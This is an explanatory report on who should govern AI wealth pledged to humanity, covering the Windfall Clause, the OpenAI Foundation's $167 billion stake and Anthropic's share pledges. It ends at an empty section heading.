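# Who Should Govern the Gains from Transformative AI That Are Pledged to Humanity

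## What has been pledged and what there is to govern

Several AI developers and some of their founders have promised to share the wealth that very powerful AI may bring. In some of these promises, the beneficiary is all of humanity. The largest one already backed by assets belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a US charity that controls the company behind ChatGPT. The foundation's interests in that company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

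An ordinary promise of money has a recipient who can enforce it. A bank can sue a borrower, and an heir can sue an executor. No one obviously has the right to collect on a promise to humanity, since none of the eight billion beneficiaries has a better claim than the rest. In practice somebody has to act for them, and whoever does gains considerable power over the money.

Here, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. A windfall is a profit so large that a firm could not earn it without such an advance, which is roughly the definition in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). The longer report of the same name (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) set an indicative threshold of annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Apple, the most profitable technology company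 of 2018, made about 0.06% that year, and the 2020 report found no firm in history that had reached 1%. A pledge is any promise by a firm or its owners to give away part of their AI wealth, whether or not a court would enforce it.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), a year before OpenAI was founded. His "common good principle" held that people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with "widely shared ethical ideals". A firm could still keep all its profits up to a very high ceiling, for which he suggested a trillion dollars a year, and would share only the excess, either equally among everyone or by some other universal rule. Almost no firm could expect to reach the ceiling, so signing up would cost next to nothing. He applied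 the same idea to countries, so that a state whose output passed, say, 90% of the world's would share the excess. Bostrom expected the principle to begin as a voluntary moral commitment and later be written into law and treaties, with requirements specific enough for outsiders to verify. O'Keefe and colleagues based the "windfall clause" on this principle, and Oxford's submission to REF, the British assessment of university research, credits the book as their starting point.

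The case for settling the matter early depends on people not knowing who stands to gain. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, told the Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, that people could declare advanced AI "not a private good" before they knew who would end up with it. Much of this is now known. A handful of companies own the leading systems, their founders know roughly what their shares are worth, and giving up control would cost particular people specific amounts of money.

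Bostrom's equal shares would require fewer decisions than most schemes, but someone would still have to check the firm's accounts, hold the money until it was paid out, and decide what counts as a universal rule. He said little about who would do this. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) later distinguished sharing the profits of AI from sharing decisions about AI. The paper was concerned with decisions about the technology, but the distinction also applies to the money, since a company can send a cheque to everyone on earth without consulting any of them.

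### Who has promised what

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the OpenAI Foundation still gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work) "benefits all of humanity". That mission includes no amount or date, but the Foundation has since committed to granting $1 billion over a year, Newsday reported in March 2026. The Foundation's first programs cover disease research, protection against the risks of AI, and support for civil society.

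All seven co-founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each is worth about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion in total. The estimate did not reflect talks then under way that reportedly valued the company at nearly double its earlier price. The co-founders have promised to give away their own property, whereas OpenAI's stake already belongs to a charity.

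Other leaders have endorsed the aim without pledging any assets. Seger and colleagues cite two examples. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said that the benefits should go to as many people as possible, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a few West Coast companies.

The remaining proposal would involve the state. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested, among other policy ideas, a public wealth fund that would hold investments in AI for citizens. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies would supply part of the initial money, and the fund would pay its returns directly to Americans. Tech Policy Press called the mechanisms vague. Fortune (2026) also reported in June that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public stake in AI companies. Either plan would benefit the citizens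 of one country, a much smaller group than OpenAI's mission covers.

The total is uncertain. In a public discussion in July 2026, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion, about half of it on the OpenAI side. Berger, who runs the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, stressed that the figure depends on the share prices of two volatile companies.

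### Five powers over the money

Deciding what happens to pledged wealth involves at least five powers, which need not all belong to one person or body. Suppose the founder of a shipping firm gives $100 million of its shares to benefit the children of Marl, an imaginary town, and divides the powers as follows.

| Power | What it covers | Who has it in Marl |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the asset | Owning the shares, voting them, deciding when to sell | A bank, as trustee |
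| Set the rate of spending | How much leaves the fund each year | The founder, who wrote 4% into the deed |
| Choose recipients | Which schools, clinics or families get the money | A panel of nine parents and teachers |
| Remove the decision-makers | Dismissing people who choose badly | The town council |
| Enforce the promise | Going to court if the money goes elsewhere | The state's attorney general |

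The panel has about $4 million a year to hand out, and a visitor would probably be told that it runs the fund. Small changes to the deed would make that untrue. If the founder had kept the right to dismiss panel members, she could influence their grants without choosing any recipients herself, because they would soon learn which grants annoyed her. If the deed had let the bank set the payout rate, the bank might choose 0.1%, since it earns fees on whatever it manages, and the panel would have only $100,000 a year to hand out. And as long as the bank refuses to sell the shares, a bad year for shipping will mean less money for Marl's schools.

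The power to enforce is easy to overlook because nobody needs it while things go well. A parent who saw the money going to the founder's yacht club might have no right to sue, since American law leaves the policing of charities mostly to state attorneys general. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the plan but attached oversight conditions, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

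Some people would say that a giver's choices don't need governing. In the *Asterisk* discussion, the political theorist Rob Reich called large-scale philanthropy an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny. Berger replied that it is broadly continuous with ordinary personal giving, in which people act on their own vision of the good. Berger's view has some force for the Anthropic founders, who will be giving away what they own. It fits the OpenAI Foundation less well, because the Foundation's shares are not anyone's personal wealth and its directors are spending on behalf of a mission to benefit all of humanity.

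### The legal forms

The bodies that might hold AI wealth come in a few legal types, and each type settles some of the five powers in advance.

A private foundation, such as the Gates Foundation, is a US charity that usually gets its money from one donor or family. It must pay out a minimum of about 5% of its assets a year, and the law limits how much of a business it may own. A public charity is any other US charity, such as Harvard University. Those payout and ownership rules don't apply to it, so its board decides how much to spend each year. Neither form gives the public a vote on who sits on the board.

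The OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, for reasons Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. It looks to many people like a private foundation because nearly all its wealth comes from one company, and Berger suspects it will eventually change category.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The profits still belong to the shareholders. OpenAI's operating business takes this form, and Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic does too. Before OpenAI's restructuring, its board chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would both control the corporation and own a stake in it.

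A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns serve public purposes. The best known is Norway's, which was built on oil revenue. At least on paper, the government can remove the fund's decision-makers, and in a democracy voters can replace the government. The public wealth fund in OpenAI's paper would be similar.

### Four tests for a distributor

O'Keefe and colleagues use the word "distributor" for the body that receives pledged wealth and decides who gets it. In their scheme, the distributor is also the other party to the firm's contract, so it can hold the firm to its promise to humanity. They proposed four considerations for judging a design, but did not offer a full design themselves. These considerations work well as tests of any arrangement, including those without a windfall clause.

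Effectiveness means how much good each dollar does. O'Keefe and colleagues allowed for a narrower version, in which the distributor aims only to repair the harm that AI causes, such as lost jobs. They also left open whether every state should get an equal share, whether the money should be divided by population, and whether poorer countries should come first, although the answers would redirect enormous sums.

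Accountability is meant to stop the people in charge from using the money for narrow or private ends. The 2020 report lists fairly ordinary tools for this, including written reasons for major decisions, a rule that two people must approve each transaction, rewards for whistleblowers, outside review, and legal duties to act for others' benefit.

In the 2019 version of the proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues described legitimacy as people feeling that the distributor spends the money fairly and for the common good. A fund could meet that standard through good publicity. The 2020 report goes further and says that all people should have some voice in the clause, since it is meant to benefit all of them. They might elect some of the decision-makers, act through international organisations, or have the right to challenge the fund's management in court. The later version is more useful because an outsider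 can check whether a right to vote or to sue exists.

The last consideration is whether developers will sign. A voluntary scheme that no firm joins distributes nothing, so the report suggests publicly celebrating firms that commit and giving them some influence over the spending. (OpenAI helped fund the report, whose lead author gave an OpenAI email address.) That influence is hard to reconcile with accountability, which is meant partly to limit powerful actors' sway over the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the four considerations will sometimes conflict and that a designer will have to trade them off. The need for consent is greatest before a firm has committed anything. Once a charity owns the shares, as in OpenAI's case, the donor has much less left to withhold, although other firms will be watching how that donor fares.

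### The $167 billion

Later sections apply these tests to foundations, governments, public funds and global bodies, and each section applies its own rule to the same sum, the $167 billion in the OpenAI Foundation's accounts. The figure comes from a tax filing obtained by The New York Times, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces much of the Times report. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI's for-profit company and rights to a further $26.8 billion of its shares. In October, OpenAI had put the Foundation's stake at about 26%, not counting those rights. The Foundation's grants for the year came to about $41 million, or 0.025% of the closing total, though the restructuring that produced most of this wealth was only about two months old at year-end.

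The $167 billion is an estimate of what the Foundation's shares are worth. The Foundation could not spend that amount quickly, because selling a quarter of a company would lower the share price. The value has almost certainly risen since the estimate, according to the Times. It is also not a windfall in the strict sense, which requires annual profit above 1% of world output. World output now exceeds $100 trillion a year, so that threshold is above $1 trillion. OpenAI's revenue, before any costs, was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Foundation's wealth mostly reflects what investors expect OpenAI to earn later. Under Bostrom's simplest rule, equal shares for everyone alive, each person would receive a single payment of about $20, before distribution costs.

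## How promises to share AI profits are triggered and enforced

A promise to share future profits needs a rule for when payment is due and someone who can collect it. The Windfall Clause, a contract that O'Keefe and colleagues designed, provides for both. No AI developer has publicly signed such a contract. Several have made looser promises, and OpenAI made a fairly strict one in 2019 but dropped it in 2025.

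### The formula

Each year, a firm that has agreed to the clause, called a signatory, compares its pre-tax profits, including those of its subsidiaries, with gross world product. The amount it owes rises in brackets, as income tax does, so a higher rate applies only to the profits above each threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues offered a set of rates only as an illustration. To show how the rates work, they imagined a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

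| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Profit in the slice | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The firm would hand over slightly less than 10% of its profit. Because the brackets move with world output, a firm that grows only as fast as the world economy never enters a higher one. The 1% bracket raises little money, but it helps legally because a firm that has paid small sums for several years will find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. These early payments would also give the distributor some practice while little money is at stake.

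### Who would owe money now

When O'Keefe and colleagues published their report in 2020, they knew of only one firm profitable enough to owe anything, the state oil company Saudi Aramco. Apple has since passed the first threshold. The International Monetary Fund put world output in 2025 at about $117 trillion, which set that threshold at $117 billion, and Apple reported about $133 billion of pre-tax profit for the fiscal year that ended that September. Under the illustrative rates, it would have owed 1% of the $16 billion above the threshold, or about $160 million.

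The AI developers that have made large promises are far from earning enough profit to trigger a payment. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, Anthropic would make about $7.4 billion of profit a year, roughly a sixteenth of what would trigger the first payment. OpenAI would also fall short, even if all of its revenue of about $50 billion a year were profit.

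The OpenAI Foundation has $167 billion in its accounts. Under the formula, a firm that earned that much in a year would owe 1% of the $50 billion above the threshold, or $500 million. It would have to earn about $1.95 trillion in a year to owe $167 billion. The Foundation reached that figure without any windfall because it holds shares, whereas a promise triggered by profit pays out only once the firm earns enough profit.

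### Why a board could lawfully sign

Directors of an American company must act in its best interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a contract to give away hundreds of billions of dollars would not breach this duty, at least in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under the business judgment rule, courts there rarely second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. The courts also expect a corporate gift to be reasonable in size, and use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide.

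A payment of $488 billion could exceed that limit in some years. But courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for a gain of more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a small startup, but nobody in 2005 could count on the options becoming worth nearly that much.

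They then estimate what signing would have cost a firm in 2019. They give the firm a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit in 2060, assume that it would then owe $488 billion every year forever, and discount future payments at 10% a year. The expected cost comes to $649 million. That is about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave away that year. In return the firm might get goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that a government seizes its assets. (Fear of seizure has prompted corporate generosity before. In 1946 Union Minière, which had made a fortune from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb, offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.)

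The $649 million depends heavily on the 41-year wait. If the windfall were ten years away and nothing else changed, the same method would give about $17 billion. If the chance of success were also 10% instead of 1%, it would give $170 billion. A board would have more trouble calling those sums reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and described the project as time-sensitive, since a firm with good prospects has more to lose by signing. Signing is probably no longer cheap for a developer that now tells investors to expect transformative AI within a few years.

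Public benefit corporations have more room to justify expensive pledges. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives its public purpose as the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could defend an expensive pledge as serving that purpose, although shareholders could still dispute how they balanced it against shareholders' financial interests.

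### Ways out of the contract

The larger the sum owed, the more a signatory would gain by avoiding payment. The most obvious way is to book the profits in a subsidiary that never signed. A well-drafted clause would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of everything it owns. A signatory also couldn't avoid payment by giving the money to shareholders as dividends before the distributor can claim it, because American companies may pay dividends only from what remains after their debts, and a binding clause would create a debt.

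A firm might also sell its AI system to a company that hasn't signed. Suppose the system is worth $3 trillion to the firm, and shareholders would keep only $1 trillion after meeting the clause. If the firm sold the system for $2 trillion, shareholders would keep less than $1 trillion, because the sale price counts as profit and the clause applies to it too. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that shareholders would lose from any price below $3 trillion. This safeguard works if both sides know what the system is worth. But if a firm transferred the underlying technology earlier, while it still looked ordinary, it would record a small profit, and the windfall would later go to a company that owes nothing.

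Spending is harder to police. A firm can keep its profits below the threshold by buying things it doesn't need, and a developer can do the same without meaning to avoid payment, by putting all it earns into computing power. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. A company could reshape much of the economy while reporting modest profits year after year. Market value would be a more reliable trigger, as O'Keefe and colleagues noted, because managers can't push it down without infuriating shareholders. But the firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

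Collection is harder under English law, where the distributor could win its case and still fail to get most of the money. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, one of a series of online posts on whether the clause would hold up in different countries, identifies the lack of useful remedies as the most serious problem. The damages an English court normally awards for breach of contract probably wouldn't compensate the distributor adequately, and in many situations the court couldn't order the firm to keep its promise instead.

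American contract law also requires both sides to act in good faith, which would help against a firm that kept to the letter of the clause while moving its AI system out of reach. English courts rarely read such a duty into a contract and have often interpreted it narrowly even when the parties wrote it in. *England & Wales & Windfalls* therefore recommends stating the agreement's purpose at the top and banning specific manoeuvres. The contract could, for instance, require a day's notice before the firm gives any intellectual property to another company in exchange for shares, so that the distributor has time to ask a court to stop it. English courts also won't enforce a bare promise to make a gift, but this is easier to fix because they will enforce one that the parties sign as a deed.

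The clause could also breach competition law if many developers signed it and urged their rivals to do the same. The British authorities might treat it as a coordinated restriction on competition, in which case the agreement would be void and the firms could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The post calls this unlikely but still advises signatories not to advertise that they have signed, which would rule out the public celebration O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind.

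Even a well-drafted clause works only if courts can control the signatory, which would by then be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the firm and access to any AI system that would help the firm in court. They accept that a tax might be better overall, but a willing firm can adopt the clause without the political majority that a tax requires.

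### The effect on competition

A firm that signs may find it harder to raise money, because investors choosing between two similar developers will prefer the one that hasn't promised to give away part of its profits in the best case. The clause could therefore put the developers that care most about the public at a disadvantage to those that care least.

O'Keefe and colleagues replied that a signatory could pay in equity, giving the distributor non-voting shares or bonds that turn into shares if a windfall arrives. It could then raise new capital by selling investors preferred shares, which have a stronger claim on the profits. This helps new investors only by shrinking what the distributor receives. If a company owes $1 billion and pays in newly issued shares, its existing shareholders lose roughly as much as if it had paid cash. If the clause exempts shares issued later, the company can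 shrink the pledge by issuing more of them. For example, if a startup has 100 shares under the clause and then sells 900 exempt ones, the pledge covers only a tenth of its profits.

Shareholders notice equity gifts. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense for its charitable commitments. Anthropic still raised a record sum, so the pledge didn't deter investors in that case, although a slower-growing company might have had more trouble.

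The problem changes if every competitor signs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an earlier mathematical model of a race to build transformative AI. Each firm in the model has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that everyone avoids a disaster, which would leave everyone with nothing.

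Firms also differ in how much they mind losing, measured in the model as "enmity", *e*. Enmity is 0 if a firm is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and 1 if it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When all the firms know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

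Suppose the winner must donate a fraction *τ* of the prize. Firms may like or dislike the chosen causes, and *d* measures how bad they think the donations are, on the same scale as enmity. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). If the winner donates half the prize and *d* is 0.2, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 and the leader's safety rises to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.40 to about 0.65, because the prize is much more likely to survive.

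Bova and colleagues found that firms often do better by joining. In their standard case, with two evenly matched firms and enmity of 0.5, both gain from pledging the entire prize as long as *d* is no more than about 0.4. With more competitors or greater enmity, firms accept causes they like even less, because racing without the clause is more dangerous. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can be fully safe even without the clause, so it gets no benefit and loses part of the prize. Firms that signed before knowing who was ahead would mostly prefer to keep the clause, but the leader would want to weaken it.

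These results depend on some generous assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and an agreement among all competitors is the kind most likely to worry a competition authority. The firms in the model also expect the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to refuse, but they leave that possibility out of their calculations. The model is therefore better evidence that firms could have a reason to sign than that the winner would pay.

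It also gives firms a reason to care who distributes the profits. If the winning company's chief executive picks the causes, rivals may dislike the donations about as much as they would dislike that executive keeping the profits. Losing would then be about as bad as it would be without a promise to share, and most of the safety benefit would disappear. The firms would do better to agree on the beneficiaries, or on an independent body to choose them, before anyone is clearly ahead.

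### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI tried a different trigger when it created a for-profit arm to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion. Later investors would have lower caps, and everything above the caps would go to the OpenAI nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues described this as a possible variant of their clause that deals more directly with inequality between individuals, since it stops a few lucky shareholders from taking the whole windfall. They also noted that, awkwardly, some shareholders would eventually own shares that could never pay them again.

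Nobody had reached that point when OpenAI abandoned the caps. In December 2024 the company argued that it needed to raise so much money that investors would want conventional equity in return. The following May, Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI would move to ordinary shares. He said the caps had made sense when a single company looked likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. The restructuring in October 2025 replaced the nonprofit's claim on everything above the caps with a stake of about 26%.

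Whether this was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the caps for all investors had added up to $1 trillion. The nonprofit would have received none of the first $1 trillion and everything after that, whereas a 26% stake gives it a share of payouts from the first dollar.

| Total paid to all owners over OpenAI's life | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
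|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The stake is worth more than the caps if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but the caps would have been worth far more in the kind of future they were meant for. *Not For Private Gain*, an April 2025 open letter whose signatories included former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, counted the caps among the protections the public stood to lose. Any dollar estimate of that loss depends mostly on a forecast of OpenAI's profits, and in the simplified case above it could be anything from nothing to several trillion dollars.

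OpenAI's defence has some merit, since a nonprofit gains little from a claim on the profits of a company that can't raise enough money to compete. But the argument about competitors would have applied to almost any serious commitment, and the company made it just as the caps were starting to look expensive. The caps were also easy to remove because the board of the nonprofit entitled to the excess profits also controlled the company that wanted to be free of the limit. A separate distributor with its own lawyers might have demanded a higher price for giving up the caps. The main outside check came from the two state attorneys general who reviewed the restructuring.

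### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic, its employees and its founders have each promised shares. The company's promise resembles a Windfall Clause paid in equity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the Fund's 846.8 million shares at about $74 billion on 23 November, the third day of public trading. The next addition would come at about $124.50 a share, compared with a price of $87.64 that day.

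A trigger based on the company's value avoids most of the accounting tricks that could defeat one based on profit. Its weakness is that the board may add shares but doesn't have to. The Fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so there is no independent distributor that could ask for the next 2%. Anthropic says it chose a company over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, including direct payments to particular groups of people. It has promised to publish more about the Fund's governance but has not announced when the Fund will distribute the money.

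About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a separate donation scheme. The company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every share pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, to which the company would add $53 billion at $95 a share. Many of these employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the stock will go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. A donor can't take money back from such a fund, but the law sets no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

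The founders' pledge to give away 80% is the least binding of the three. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that, in the company's filing, the percentage applies to their "personal equity in Anthropic", not to everything they own. The same filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders haven't decided when they will give, or to whom. They could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or something else.

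The value of the founders' pledges has grown very quickly, from about $21 billion based on Forbes's earlier estimates of their wealth to $112 billion in the Associated Press's valuation, which used the price of the November share sale. The founders are barred from selling most of their shares, possibly until November 2027, so a lack of large gifts before then would be weak evidence of their intentions. They could have made a binding pledge, however. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the Founders Pledge, under which technology entrepreneurs commit to giving a percentage of what they make when they sell their shares.

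The founders would keep most of their power over the company if they gave away the shares. They jointly own a company that holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua notes that a founder who kept only 2% of their shares would still have a say in how to cast those votes, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board. Founders can also have some influence through donated shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

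### The record of the Giving Pledge

The Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, is the best guide to how such promises turn out. Billionaires who join promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Like the Anthropic founders' pledge, it has no legal force.

In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, judged that eight of the 22 American signers who had died had kept the promise. It found that Laura and John Arnold were the only living original signers who had already given away half their wealth. The combined wealth of the 32 original signers who were still billionaires had grown 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation. About 80% of the roughly $206 billion that the original group had donated had gone to private foundations, where much of it could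 stay invested for years.

The Giving Pledge's organisers called the report misleading and said it relied on incomplete data. Private gifts and unsettled estates are hard for outsiders to trace. The figures for living signers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who plans to give in a will can stay rich without breaking the pledge. The count for signers who have died is more troubling, since they had no time left to give, but it covers only 22 people. O'Keefe and colleagues point to psychological studies in which people gave more after committing in advance, so the pledge may have raised donations even among signers who gave less than half.

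Many signers had trouble keeping up with their pledges because their fortunes grew faster than they gave. The Anthropic founders could avoid this because they have promised a proportion of their shares. A founder who transferred 80% of them in 2027 would have kept the promise whatever happened to the share price afterwards.

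## How the OpenAI Foundation holds and spends its share

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares in OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on a founder keeping a promise. But most of the people it wants to help can't use shares in a private company, so the Foundation has to turn them into cash first. Its directors decide when to do that, how much to raise and who gets the money.

### The October 2025 restructuring

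In the restructuring, the charity gave up its claim on profits above the caps and received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The stake was then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. For example, if a share was worth $100 in October 2025 and the warrant lets the Foundation buy at $1,000, the Foundation would gain $500 on each share covered if the price in 2040 were $1,500, but nothing if it were $900. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that, when the deal closed, OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers. The company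 was worth about $500 billion at the time, so a tenfold rise in the share price would bring its value to about $5 trillion, or more if it issued new shares.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N, which only it holds and which let it appoint and remove the company's directors. This power doesn't depend on its 26% stake, so the Foundation could apparently sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board.

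On the day the deal closed, Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means technical work to protect society from the risks of AI. He gave no deadline for spending the money.

### From shares to grants

The $167 billion in the Foundation's tax filing includes $26.8 billion of share rights. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, describes these rights as warrants. If they are the warrant from the restructuring, about a sixth of the Foundation's wealth won't become shares until 2040, if at all.

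The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about three times what it had at the start of the year. Its payout rate of 0.025% would be extraordinarily low for a charity with its money in a bank, but the Foundation received its new shares late in the year, and they didn't trade on a stock exchange. To sell them, it would have had to find private buyers, probably with the company's agreement.

This explanation gets weaker with time. To raise $1 billion at the year-end price, the Foundation would have to sell about 0.7% of its ordinary shares, or slightly less than 0.2% of the company. A company that raises as much money as OpenAI does could presumably find buyers for that. Raising the full $25 billion would mean selling nearly 5% of the company, which would be harder to do quickly without lowering the price. The directors may also prefer to wait because they expect the shares to rise, but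 that would be a choice rather than an inability to sell.

A stock-market listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares, because it would have a daily market price and many more potential buyers. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but said it had not decided on the timing, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The Foundation might still have to wait some months to sell, since companies usually stop large shareholders from selling straight after a listing. Investors would also watch its sales, because a controlling shareholder that sells can appear to have lost confidence in the company. If OpenAI issued new shares to the public, the Foundation's 26% stake would shrink, but its Class N shares would still let it appoint the board.

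In March 2026, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the charity expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, and that some of it would count towards the $25 billion. News reports called this a pledge, which is a slightly firmer commitment than Taylor made. By early December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, 凤凰网 reported. It had therefore reached the target early for approvals. Payments usually come later because many large research grants run for several years.

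| Stage | Amount | Share of the $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to disease research and AI resilience, with no deadline | $25 billion | 15% |
| Approved in the eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Granted in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |

At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion, even if it spent nothing on other causes. If its shares rose by just 0.6% a year, its wealth would be the same after those 25 years as it was at the start.

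The amounts are still a large increase for this charity. OpenAI's 2024 tax return lists about $7.6 million in grants, including some for a study of basic income. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and treats that drop as the point when it went dormant as a grantmaker. But OpenAI moved its operations into the for-profit arm in 2019, so much of the earlier spending probably went to running a research lab.

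Nearly all of the 2025 grants came from one program, the People-First AI Fund. It gave $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). A second round in October 2026 gave $50 million to 163 more. Recipients can spend the grants without restrictions and use any company's AI tools or none, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). These terms address the concern that a charity that owns a quarter of an AI company could easily use such grants to find the company new customers.

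The Foundation was still developing its larger programs in mid-2026. Inside Philanthropy listed $100 million for disease research focused on Alzheimer's and an initial $250 million to help people through economic change. More than $130 million was close to final approval for AI resilience, a program that covers biological threats, the effects of AI on children, and independent tests of AI models.

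### What a public charity is free to do

If the Foundation were a private foundation, it would have to pay out at least about 5% a year, or roughly $8.4 billion. That is about 200 times what it granted in 2025 and more than eight times what it approved in most of 2026. Having shares that are hard to sell wouldn't exempt it, but it could meet part of the requirement by giving shares away.

A private foundation and its insiders together can generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares. The OpenAI Foundation has a larger stake than that, as well as special shares that give it the power to choose the board. If it were a private foundation, it would probably have to find an exception, sell some of its holding or give up some of its control. It would also be almost completely barred from business dealings with its directors and major donors, whereas a public charity may deal with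 insiders at a fair price.

As a public charity, the Foundation can keep most of its wealth in one company for as long as its directors like. Congress wrote the stricter rules for private foundations largely because it worried about charities that held on to a family firm and gave little away. It exempted public charities on the theory that they depend on wide public support and have to keep their supporters happy. That theory is hard to apply to a charity that received almost all its wealth in a single transaction with a company it controls.

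### The directors and their staff

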